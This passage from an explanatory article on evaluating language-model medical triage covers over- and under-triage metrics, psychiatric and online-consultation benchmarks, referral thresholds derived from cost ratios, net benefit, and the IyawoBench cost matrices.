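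GPT-4.1 under-triages and over-triages at the same rate when each error is divided by the number of cases where it was possible. Its under-triage errors make up a far larger share of all cases only because more cases could be under-triaged. By the same measure, GPT-5-mini leans towards under-triage and Gemini 2.5 Pro towards over-triage. Gemini recognised 260 of the 262 emergencies but over-triaged more than a third of the other cases.

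Half of the clear cases are emergencies, probably a much larger share than among users of a public chatbot. If only 5% of cases were emergencies and the mix of other cases stayed the same, GPT-5.4's multiple-choice over-triage would rise from 14% of cases to about 27%. Linzmayer and colleagues tested how much the mix mattered by leaving out one collection at a time. The best and worst models kept their ranks, but some scores changed by up to 13.5 percentage points, and GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth without the Reddit posts.

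Accuracy at a single triage level can mislead too. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made almost no errors on cases that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but only because they recommended this for most cases at every level. Llama was wrong on 84% of the patients who could have stayed at home.

### Signed and absolute error

A mean error can summarise direction and size in one number. The evaluator numbers the levels from 1 (least urgent) to 4 (most urgent) and subtracts the correct level from the assigned one:

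Signed error = assigned level − correct level

A positive signed error is over-triage and a negative one is under-triage. Absolute error is the same difference without its sign. If a model places one patient a level too high and another a level too low, its mean signed error is 0 and its mean absolute error is 1. Neither measure can replace the other, because signed error shows whether the model tends to over-triage or under-triage, while absolute error shows how far its ratings typically are from the correct level.

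Most errors on AcuityBench were off by one level. If all of GPT-5.4's errors were, its mean absolute error was 0.23 in both formats, but its mean signed error, with over-triage counted as positive, was +0.06 in multiple choice and −0.13 in conversation. The signed error also depends on the mix of cases, because a test made up mostly of emergencies has few cases that can be over-triaged.

### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

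A test with equal numbers of cases at each level avoids most of that problem. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each one into a message from the patient or someone close to them, with instructions to include every fact that affected urgency.

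Six of the 1,680 planned responses were missing. The rest contained 786 errors, of which 763 were over-triage and 23 were under-triage. The mean signed error was +0.47 levels and the mean absolute error was about 0.49. The two are close because so few errors were under-triage.

| Correct level | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46% | 54% | not possible | 0.57 |
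| Within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.86 |
| 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% | 0.48 |
| Immediate | 94% | not possible | 6% | 0.06 |

Over-triage and under-triage were each possible in about 1,250 responses, so the case mix does not explain the imbalance. The reference standard explains part of it. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and at least 75% of the raters agreed on one level for 62 vignettes. On those 62, over-triage was 36.1% against the levels that the researchers had specified in advance but 23.1% against the clinicians' choices, which tended to be more urgent. Over-triage errors still outnumbered under-triage errors by 214 to 37. However, the clinicians were not a panel of specialists. Only one was recorded as a psychiatrist, and the specialty of 38 was unknown or unspecific.

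The 23 missed emergencies came from nine vignettes, and Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick together accounted for 14 of the misses. In all 23, the chatbot chose a rating one level too low and reported high confidence. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed a patient with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. In their explanations, these chatbots typically described the patient's collapse in functioning but gave more weight to the absence of a suicide plan.

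In a second version of the test, the chatbots had no definitions of the levels and gave a one-sentence recommendation in their own words. Under-triage stayed at 1.4% of responses, and over-triage fell from about 46% to 40%. AcuityBench's conversational format, by contrast, had increased under-triage for every model. One possible reason is that a single sentence about when to seek care is too short for a soft opening followed by emergency warnings.

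### Ranking patients and drawing the line

A triage system can lose accuracy by misjudging which patients are sicker, or by ranking them correctly but setting the cut-off for urgency in the wrong place. A new cut-off may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires better medical judgement.

Suppose a chatbot assesses equal numbers of patients at the four psychiatric levels. It labels every routine case "within a week", every within-a-week case "24–48 hours" and everyone else "immediate". It labels only the true emergencies correctly, so its accuracy is 25%, but it ranks patients by urgency almost perfectly. If its developer treats "within a week" as routine and "24–48 hours" as within a week, accuracy rises to 75%. The remaining errors are patients who needed care within 24 to 48 hours. Relabelling can't separate them from the emergencies, because the chatbot gave both groups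 the same label.

To look for this pattern, Weilnhammer and colleagues first measured how well each chatbot's levels followed the correct order, using Kendall's tau-b (1 for perfect agreement in rank, 0 for no association). The chatbots scored within a narrow range, 0.79 to 0.87, while their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the answers. Giving each chatbot its own boundaries between levels improved the fit greatly, but giving each its own ability to tell the levels apart added little.

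For the third analysis, the researchers found the relabelling that made each chatbot most accurate on the original messages, then applied it unchanged to answers about new messages that GPT-5.4 had written from the same vignettes. For the 13 chatbots still available, mean accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none recognised fewer emergencies. This is good evidence that much of the over-triage came from where the chatbots set the boundaries between urgency levels, but weaker evidence that relabelling would work in practice, because the new messages described the same patients in different words.

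Some errors were failures of ranking. A chatbot gave the same "24–48 hours" answer for the patient with severe panic and for many patients who could wait a week. If a developer relabelled that answer as an emergency to catch the patient with panic, the system would over-triage the others.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, drew the same distinction using probabilities. They asked models how likely each patient in the Mount Sinai vignettes was to need emergency care, and in a separate query asked what the patient should do. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

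These scores are inflated because the emergencies were 64 variants of four vignettes. When Yamin and colleagues added textbook emergencies and counted the boundary cases between the top two levels as emergencies, the scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. The models still ranked patients well, but they used different cut-offs when they weren't told how to weigh over-triage against under-triage.

At ChatGPT Health's false-alarm rate of about 10%, probabilities from GPT-5-mini, its apparent underlying model, would have identified more emergencies than the product did. A badly placed decision threshold therefore does not fully explain the product's misses, although Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce its exact configuration.

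### What severe under-triage leaves out

Mean errors can hide a few dangerous mistakes among many small ones. Some evaluators therefore count severe under-triage separately, usually defining it as an answer at least two levels too low. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) used this definition on 300 messages sent to an online medical service. Their levels were self-care, a scheduled visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency referral.

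The four leading language models had no severe under-triage, while two older types of text classifier had rates of 31% and 27%. The denominator seems to be the 26 emergencies, since 8 of 26 is 31%. It cannot be all 300 messages, because the classifier with the 31% rate under-triaged only 13.7% of them by any amount. With so few emergencies, zero severe errors is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The labels are also less authoritative than AcuityBench's, because two researchers settled them by revising Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers without involving clinicians.

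A severe-error rate is useful only alongside the rate for errors of any size, because a model can have no severe under-triage and still miss most emergencies. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 11 of the 26 emergencies and rated the other 15 one level lower, so none of those errors counted as severe. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, all three models scored 100% on a lenient safety measure, which counted an error only if a model recommended on-the-spot treatment for a patient who needed immediate referral. But one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies to referral later the same day.

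### When the correct answer is a question

All these scales assume that the patient has given enough information for someone to choose a level. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) drops that assumption by revealing each patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the correct action is either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases from real consultations and follow-up questions, and a public health doctoral student and a medical trainee reviewed the cases that raised doubts. GPT-5.5 also classified the models' replies.

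Eleven models answered 269 test stages. Given a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do, Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct on 63.9% of them and Qwen3-32B on 62.8%. In the 146 stages that called for professional care, Claude failed to recommend it 26 times and Qwen 6 times. In the 123 stages that did not, Claude recommended it 43 times and Qwen 63 times.

Asking for information was correct in 74 stages, but the models did so only 33.5% of the time with the instruction and 19.0% without it. When they failed to ask, they most often recommended a non-urgent appointment. Hua and colleagues count this as unnecessary care, although the patient may turn out to need the appointment. The error is deciding too soon, which a scale of urgency can't represent. On the public half of the test, average accuracy with the instruction was 58.4% across all stages and 73.9% counting only the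 final stage of each case.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) used the same 135 public stages but had models give a probability for each action, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, 60.0%, compared with 35.6% for a rule that recommended non-urgent care to everyone. The model chose to ask in 10 of the 37 stages where that was correct.

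*TeleMedBench* (2026) tested more recent systems, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, in simulated online consultations. The models met its requirements for triage and referral more consistently than those for medication and follow-up, but the share of requirements met does not show whether a model's triage errors were over-triage or under-triage. *ELICITED* scores the questions a model asks separately from the urgency level it assigns after reading a completed conversation. Models that did well on one did not consistently do well on the other.

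### Scoring against physicians who disagree

On AcuityBench's 170 boundary cases, the models chose one of the two accepted levels 74% to 91% of the time. Their correct answers leaned in the same direction as their errors on clear cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent of the two levels 75% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 37% of the time.

Physicians disagreed too much on the 217 ambiguous cases to settle on one level or an adjacent pair, so Linzmayer and colleagues compared the spread of a model's five answers with the spread of the physicians' votes. A physician who accepted two levels contributed half a vote to each. For example, two physicians might say "within weeks", two "24–48 hours" and one "emergency", while the model says "24–48 hours" all five times. To match the physicians, two of the model's answers would have to move down one level and one would have to move up one level.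 That is three moves for five answers, or 0.6 levels per answer. This measure is called the Wasserstein distance.

They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the two spreads but ignores the order of the levels. In the example, a model that always output "within weeks" would get the same divergence as one that always output "24–48 hours", but its Wasserstein distance would be 0.8. The Wasserstein distance is more informative for triage because it takes the order into account.

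Across the 12 models, the Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 levels. The models' answers varied much less than the physicians'. Even when Linzmayer and colleagues pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than half fell on one level in 91% of the ambiguous cases. On average, the pooled answers were 0.32 levels more urgent than the physicians'.

A model can give good advice and still have a large distance. In the example above, the model scored 0.6 because it never varied, although it gave the panel's median answer every time. A patient needs one recommendation, and most would not want it to change each time they asked. The distance is better suited to testing whether a model's uncertainty resembles that of physicians. It needs a signed measure beside it because it does not distinguish over-triage from under-triage.

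Disagreement among clinicians also limits how meaningful any accuracy score can be. In the psychiatric study, two clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed 63% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58% of the time. Given those rates, 53% accuracy on the prespecified levels looks less like a failure of medical knowledge.

Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' votes on 20 of the most disputed AcuityBench cases, then asked it to choose a level for each case and name the question its choice depended on. An emergency physician from outside the panel rated its account of that question at least 4 out of 5 in all 20 cases, but agreed with its level in only 10 and with the panel's median in 6. In one case, a person's pupils were unequal after a blow to the head, and both the physician and GPT-5.4 thought the right level depended on whether the difference was new.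 The physician would have sent the patient to the emergency department, but GPT-5.4 recommended monitoring at home.

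## How much worse is a missed case? Cost ratios and referral thresholds

Two clinicians can agree that a patient has a 5% chance of needing emergency care and still disagree about whether to refer them, because one worries more about missing an emergency and the other about filling the hospital with people who don't need it. The cost ratio, R, is how many times worse someone judges a missed case to be than an unneeded referral. Once somebody has chosen R, a short calculation gives the probability of need above which a patient should be referred.

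### The referral threshold

Suppose an unneeded referral costs 1 unit of harm and a missed case costs R units. A patient has a probability p of needing the referral. Referring does harm only if the patient did not need it, so its average cost is 1 − p. Not referring does harm only if the patient did need it, so its average cost is pR. Referring costs less when

1 − p < pR, or p > 1/(1 + R)

If a missed case is R times as bad as an unneeded referral, the referral threshold is 1/(1 + R). The threshold is 10% when R is 9, 2% when R is 49, and 50% when the two errors are equally bad. A threshold t corresponds to a cost ratio of R = (1 − t)/t.

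The rule comes from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who wrote about treatment rather than referral. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. Let B be the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), so R is B/H. The cost of a missed case is therefore the benefit the patient lost by not being referred, which can be much smaller than the harm of the illness. For example, a patient with an untreatable fatal disease may lose little by not being referred.

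The formula assumes that the clinician must decide with the information at hand. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a third option, testing first, which produces two thresholds. The physician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and acts on the result in between. A triage system that can ask another question or request an electrocardiogram needs two thresholds for the same reason.

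Clinical trials can supply part of the ratio. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a stroke or serious bleeding in 1% of the people who take it. If these events are all equally bad, the drug is worthwhile only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%, because a more effective treatment makes a missed case worse.

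Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the right threshold also depends on what the model predicts. The 5% in this example applies to a model that predicts the heart attack itself. If a model instead predicts whether the patient has a disease that causes a heart attack in half of untreated patients, the threshold is 1%/(20% × 50%), or 10%. A developer who used the 5% threshold with the second model would treat too many people.

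### Expected cost and net benefit

The same ratio can score a whole system. Its expected cost is the average harm per patient:

Expected cost = (R × missed cases + unneeded referrals) / number of patients

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a related score, net benefit, in 2006. It starts from the correct referrals and subtracts the unneeded ones, after weighting them by the odds at the referral threshold t:

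Net benefit = correct referrals/n − (unneeded referrals/n) × t/(1 − t)

The odds t/(1 − t) equal 1/R. At a threshold of 10% they are 1/9, so nine unneeded referrals cancel out the benefit of one correct referral. Vickers and colleagues compare the odds to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars. Net benefit equals the share of patients who need referral minus (expected cost / R), so the two scores rank systems in the same order at any given R.

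Suppose 1,000 patients use a triage service and 50 of them need a referral. System A finds 48 of the 50 and makes 300 unneeded referrals. System B finds 42 and makes 120 unneeded referrals.

| | Found | Missed | Unneeded referrals | Net benefit at 10% (R = 9) | Net benefit at 2% (R = 49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 48 | 2 | 300 | 0.0147 | 0.0419 |
| **System B** | 42 | 8 | 120 | 0.0287 | 0.0396 |
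| **Refer everyone** | 50 | 0 | 950 | −0.0556 | 0.0306 |
| **Refer no one** | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is better at the 10% threshold, and A is better at 2%. B's score of 0.0287 at the 10% threshold is equivalent to finding 28.7 patients per 1,000 with no unneeded referrals. A finds 6 more patients than B but makes 180 more unneeded referrals, or 30 for each extra patient, so the ranking changes at R = 30, a threshold of about 3.2%.

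A system is not worth using if it cannot beat the policies in the last two rows. Referring everyone finds the 2 patients whom A misses but adds 650 unneeded referrals, so it becomes the best policy only when R exceeds 325. B is better than referring no one only when R is above about 2.9. Where referring everyone is the usual practice, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the gain as unneeded procedures avoided. At the 10% threshold, B avoids 830 unneeded referrals but misses 8 patients, each of whom counts as much as 9 unneeded referrals. This is equivalent to avoiding 758 unneeded referrals without missing anyone.

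A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for referring everyone and referring no one. A and B give only yes or no, so their counts stay the same along the curve and only the weight on unneeded referrals changes. If a system produces probabilities, its counts change too, because moving the threshold changes who is referred. The probabilities must therefore be accurate as well as correctly ordered. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by 10. The model would rank patients the same way and have the same area under the ROC curve, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would be told his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the uncertainty of net benefit, mentions a real comparison in which the prostate cancer model that ranked men better (0.67 against 0.61) had less accurate probabilities.

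The value of R at which the ranking changes depends on how many patients need referral. If only 10 of the 1,000 needed it, and both systems kept the same error rates among patients who did and did not need referral, A would find about 1.2 more patients than B for 188 more unneeded referrals, and the ranking would change at R = 156. This value is also uncertain when few patients need referral. In the original example, the ranking would change at R = 36 if A had found one fewer of these patients and at R = 26 if it had found one more.

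Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance should not decide between systems. Someone choosing between two bus routes would take the one that is faster on average, even if the difference could be due to chance. They accept that confidence intervals help in deciding whether to do more research. They also describe how to adjust net benefit for the burden of any test a system requires. The evaluator asks a clinician for the most patients they would test to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtracts 1 divided by that number from the system's net benefit. At the 2% threshold, A's net benefit is 0.0023 higher than B's. If A needed a blood test that a clinician would give to at most 400 people to find one case, the evaluator would subtract 0.0025, and A would no longer lead.

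### Where the cost ratio comes from

In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) asked 313 Dutch general practitioners (GPs) what risk they would accept of missing acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and some conditions that threaten to become one. For a patient without typical symptoms, 34% of the GPs would accept a risk of at most 0.1% to 0.5%, and 37% a risk of 0.5% to 1%. For each case, 21% would accept 5 to 10 unneeded referrals, 26% would accept 10 to 25, and 19% would accept 25 to 50.

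These answers seem to imply very different ratios. If a GP refers anyone whose risk is above 1%, R is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999. Accepting 10 to 25 unneeded referrals per case suggests an R of 10 to 25. They differ partly because the second question is about the average referred patient, while R describes the borderline patient, whose risk is lower. For example, a GP with a 1% threshold could still find a heart problem in one of every 20 people referred.

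Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, give an example of how large this gap can be. Among women with a level of the blood marker CA125 at or above the usual cut-off of 35, 9% have ovarian cancer, which would suggest an R of about 10. But a woman whose level is exactly 35 has only a 1% risk, so referring her implies an R of 99.

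The Dutch GPs' two targets were also hard to meet together. Harskamp and colleagues estimate that GPs relying on clinical judgement could miss fewer than 1% of cases only by referring almost everyone, while limiting unneeded referrals to 25 to 50 per case would mean missing 1% to 5%. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, by Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, follows up a survey in which emergency clinicians, too, were uncomfortable sending patients home even when the risk was very low.

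An official referral threshold implies a cost ratio, R, even when the guideline doesn't state one. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends urgent referral for most suspected cancers in England and Wales when the risk reaches 3%. In 2015 it lowered the threshold from 5%, which raised the implied R from 19 to about 32. According to Nicholson and colleagues, NICE chose 3% by clinical consensus, weighing earlier diagnosis against patients' anxiety and the burden on the health service. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 150,921 adults to study thresholds of 2% and 1%, which would imply ratios of 49 and 99.

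Patients often accept far more unneeded referrals than professionals do. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013), 72 patients and 50 professionals chose between two versions of a bowel scan. One version found 10 percentage points more of the cancers but gave more false alarms. Each false alarm led to an unnecessary camera examination of the bowel, which tears the bowel in about 1 in 500 people. The typical professional accepted up to 1,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer. The typical patient accepted 4,250, the most the experiment offered, so the true figure may be higher. To find one more polyp, a growth that can become cancer, the typical professional accepted up to 6 extra false alarms and the typical patient up to 22.

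People may not have been weighing those numbers exactly. The patients' ratio for cancer was about 193 times their ratio for polyps, but most of that difference comes from how common the two conditions were in the experiment (0.2% for cancer and 25% for polyps). Patients accepted a drop in specificity of 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps. If they were reacting to these percentages rather than to the number of people affected, the ratio of 4,250 is weak evidence of how much they value detecting one cancer. For cancer, 38% of patients would not trade at all, compared with 6% of professionals, even after an interviewer emphasised the harms.

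*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower ratio among 1,018 members of the British public. Participants chose between screening programmes that differed in deaths prevented, false positives, false negatives and other outcomes. They weighed one false negative about as heavily as 11 false positives, though rounding in the published figures means the ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 15. This ratio leaves out the risk of death, the main reason to fear a missed cancer, because the study presented deaths as a separate outcome. Participants weighed one death more heavily than 100 false positives. The ratio is also an average across all participants, although about two-thirds mostly wanted screening regardless of its harms and only about a quarter traded benefits against harms.

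In a study of multi-cancer tests, GPs put more weight on avoiding missed cancers than the public did, the opposite of the result for bowel scans. Buckell, Madyiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, asked 251 GPs and 1,005 members of the public in England about hypothetical tests of blood, stool, urine or breath for people with possible cancer symptoms. To accept a negative predictive value 4 percentage points lower, the public wanted a positive predictive value 12.5 points higher, while GPs wanted one 32.5 points higher. These figures cannot be converted into R without knowing how many people test positive and negative, because each predictive value is a rate among people with the same test result.

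| Whose judgement | Error being avoided | R | Referral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Boone and colleagues | Missed polyp | 6 | 14% |
| Patients, Boone and colleagues | Missed polyp | 22 | 4.3% |
| Dutch GPs, most common answer | Missed heart case | 10–25 | 3.8–9.1% |
| British public, Dennison and colleagues | Missed cancer, with deaths counted separately | about 11 | about 8% |
| NICE since 2015 | Missed cancer | about 32 | 3% |
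| Professionals, Boone and colleagues | Missed cancer | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| Patients, Boone and colleagues | Missed cancer | 4,250 or more | 0.02% or less |

In the worked example, the ratios for polyps would favour system B, the NICE ratio would narrowly favour system A, and the ratios for cancer from the bowel scan experiment would favour referring everyone. Much of this spread reflects real differences between the diseases and between the tests that follow a referral. The fairest comparison is between groups within one study, where the ratios for patients and professionals differed by a factor of more than three.

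Economists calculate the ratio from health outcomes and spending instead of asking people for it. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, compared nine tools that ambulance crews could use to choose between a major trauma centre and a local hospital. They simulated individual patients in the British system and assumed that people with an Injury Severity Score (ISS) of 16 or more did worse if only a local hospital treated them. Such evaluations count the years of healthy life lost through under-triage and the extra spending caused by over-triage.

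Setting the cost ratio, R, still requires a value judgement, because somebody must put a price on a year of healthy life. Suppose a severely injured patient loses half a year of healthy life by going to the wrong hospital, and an unneeded trip to a trauma centre costs £1,000. R is then 10 if the health service values a healthy year at £20,000, and 15 if it values one at £30,000. R also depends on how much trauma centres help patients, which is difficult to measure.

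### Is any single ratio defensible?

*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. A young parent with a suspicious blood test may want a biopsy at a 3% risk of cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may wait until the risk is 15%. Harskamp and colleagues conclude that science cannot determine what ratio of referrals to missed cases is acceptable, and that people outside medicine should help decide.

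Nicholson and colleagues object to a single threshold even within cancer care. A chest X-ray or a stool test is cheap and does little harm, which justifies a lower threshold, whereas an endoscopy costs more and carries more risk. Once a model or test exists, they would set its threshold by cost-effectiveness analysis instead of building every new model to match 3%. R can also change with demand. The formulas above give the 300th unneeded referral the same weight as the first, but it may delay other patients if the clinic is already full.

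Every system that gives a yes or no answer strikes some balance between the two errors, so a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving R out. Scoring the system by accuracy treats the errors as equally bad. The usual reply to the objection is to report net benefit over a range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across that range. In their prostate cancer example, they stop at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Their model is better than biopsying everyone, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, which they think are too low for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis.

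This reply works well when one system is best throughout the range. If reasonable thresholds run from 2% to 10%, the curves for systems A and B cross within that range, and someone still has to choose between them. The evaluator can report the crossing point, so that a hospital only has to decide whether a missed case is more or less than 30 times as bad as an unneeded referral, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. The range also needs a justification from outside the evaluation, because a developer could otherwise pick the one in which its own product wins. For a system that issues several referrals at once, each service may need its own ratio before the costs are added up.

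### Telling a language model the ratio: the Johns Hopkins experiment

A hospital could try to balance over-triage against under-triage by writing the cost ratio into a language model's instructions. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond correctly to such instructions. They used the 2024 open-weight models Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 32 billion).

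The patients were 768 women in a well-known data set on diabetes among the Pima people of Arizona. Each prompt listed eight facts about a woman, such as her age, blood glucose and body mass index, and asked the model to classify her risk of developing diabetes as HIGH or LOW in one word. Another sentence in the prompt stated how bad a missed case was compared with an unneeded alert. It used one of 11 ratios, in which the two errors were equally bad or either one was 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 times as bad as the other. The researchers worded this sentence in three ways. The original referred to the cost of a false negative, the second to missing a patient, and the third to a missed diagnosis being more serious than an unnecessary alert.

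In decision theory, raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of an unneeded alert lowers the threshold from 33% to about 5%, so every patient's answer should shift towards HIGH. Raising the cost of an unneeded alert from 2 to 20 times that of a missed case should shift it towards LOW. Liu and colleagues measured the shift from the probabilities the model gave to HIGH and LOW, which can reveal a change even when the final answer stays the same. A model passed with a given wording if the answers for most patients shifted in the right direction in both tests. Each cell below gives the share of patients whose answers shifted correctly when missed cases became costlier, then the share when unneeded alerts did.

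| Model | Original wording | "Missing a patient" | "Missed diagnosis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 99.9%, 78.6% | 62.4%, 48.7% | 19.8%, 97.0% |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | 94.4%, 85.8% | 74.1%, 22.1% | 0.3%, 37.4% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 88.7%, 6.4% | 93.6%, 15.1% | 77.9%, 17.8% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 90.9%, 10.7% | 78.8%, 40.8% | 7.6%, 96.5% |

Only 2 of the 12 combinations passed, and both paired a larger model with the original wording. With the third wording, Qwen 32B responded in the wrong direction, moving only 2 of the 768 women towards HIGH when the instructions made a missed diagnosis 20 times as serious instead of twice. The smaller models mostly reacted to the size of the number, not to which error it described. With the original wording, Qwen 7B moved towards HIGH by almost exactly the same amount whichever error the instructions made more serious.

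The count of two depends somewhat on which ratios are compared. If the multiple rises from 2 to 10 instead, the average shift goes the right way on both sides for 4 of the 12 combinations, including Llama 70B with all three wordings. A second test checked whether the answers moved in the right order across all five multiples on each side. The same two combinations did best, with answers in the right order on both sides for 78% and 85% of patients. No other combination did this for more than 38% of patients.

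The models had the information they needed but failed to combine it into a correct decision. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and could recover the patient's risk about as well as standard statistical models do, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.83. The classifiers could also recover which error the prompt had called costlier, although in the early layers this mostly reflected the different words in the two prompts. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the internal activity to see whether the answers changed.

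When the prompt said nothing about costs, all four models leaned towards answering HIGH, to varying degrees. Llama 70B found 93% of the women who developed diabetes and wrongly flagged 53% of the others, while Qwen 7B found 98% and wrongly flagged 72%. About 35% of the women in the data set had diabetes, so Qwen 7B's default is better only if a missed case is more than about 7 times as bad as an unneeded alert. Telling the models that the two errors were equally costly moved all of them towards LOW. If a hospital installs such a model without measuring its default, the model's alerts will reflect a cost ratio that nobody chose.

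Liu and colleagues used one small data set and models that had to answer in a single word. They did not test models that reason before answering, which might do better, or measure whether the shifts were as large as the ratios required. Until someone shows that a model handles such instructions reliably, it is safer to ask it for a probability and have ordinary software compare that with 1/(1 + R). The ratio is then visible and easy to change, though the hospital must still check that the probabilities are accurate.

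### IyawoBench: a cost for every kind of error

One cost ratio is not enough when a system has more than two triage levels. *IyawoBench v2.0* has three (treatment at the health centre, same-day referral and immediate referral), so it sets a cost for each pairing of correct and assigned level. The main set of costs is meant for a clinic with moderate resources. The paper's two authors work for Iyawo Health, which runs a triage platform in Nigerian clinics. They tested models on 200 synthetic patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 primary health centres.

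| Correct level | Assigned: treat here | Assigned: refer today | Assigned: refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treat here** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Refer today** | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| **Refer now** | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The ratios are modest, despite the 20-point penalty for treating an emergency on the spot. The penalty for rating an emergency as "refer today" is 8 points and the penalty for the opposite error is 2, so R is 4 and a model should refer immediately whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 20%. R is 5 between "treat here" and "refer today", and 20/3, or about 7, between the two extremes. These ratios are close to the lowest in the survey evidence, although many of the emergencies were meningitis, sepsis or severe malaria. The authors call the penalties illustrative and say that each health system needs to set its own.

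The benchmark's "lenient" sensitivity ignores the 8-point error. Llama 3.1 8B scored 100% on it despite downgrading 77 of 100 emergencies. A rule that answered "refer today" for every patient would also score 100%, although it would send nobody immediately. The benchmark's strict sensitivity accepts only "refer now", because waiting until later in the day could kill a patient with meningitis or severe sepsis.

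Extensive over-triage can go unnoticed when a model sends every emergency immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B both did so, but each put only 5 of the 60 "refer today" patients at the correct level. Claude sent 51 of them to hospital immediately and kept 4 at the centre. Llama sent 34 immediately and kept 21 at the centre, and keeping them is the worse mistake.

The average costs in *IyawoBench v2.0* need correcting. It reports 1.86 points per patient for Llama 70B and 1.91 for Claude, and names Llama 70B the best model for this setting. Its published costs and error counts instead give 0.91 to 1.00 for Llama 70B and 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude, which reverses the order. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how far the models over-triaged the patients who could stay. Sending everyone to hospital immediately would cost 1.20, and Llama 3.1 8B comes to about 3.8. The correction also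 brings both larger models below 1.5, the benchmark's cutoff for a viable model. Some of the benchmark's failure labels are also wrong. For example, it says that Llama 70B systematically downgrades emergencies, but that model downgraded none.

Two alternative sets of costs represent clinics with other priorities. In the set where missed emergencies cost the most, the rule that sends everyone immediately has the best published score. The other set represents nearly full hospitals, where sending a patient with a minor illness immediately costs 8 points. Llama 3.1 8B has the best published score there, at 1.31 points per patient. If that figure is right, each of the model's 77 downgraded emergencies can have cost at most 3.4 points, less than half the cost of one needless immediate referral. Few clinicians would defend that ratio for meningitis, which is a reason to check the ratios in a set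 of costs before relying on its ranking.

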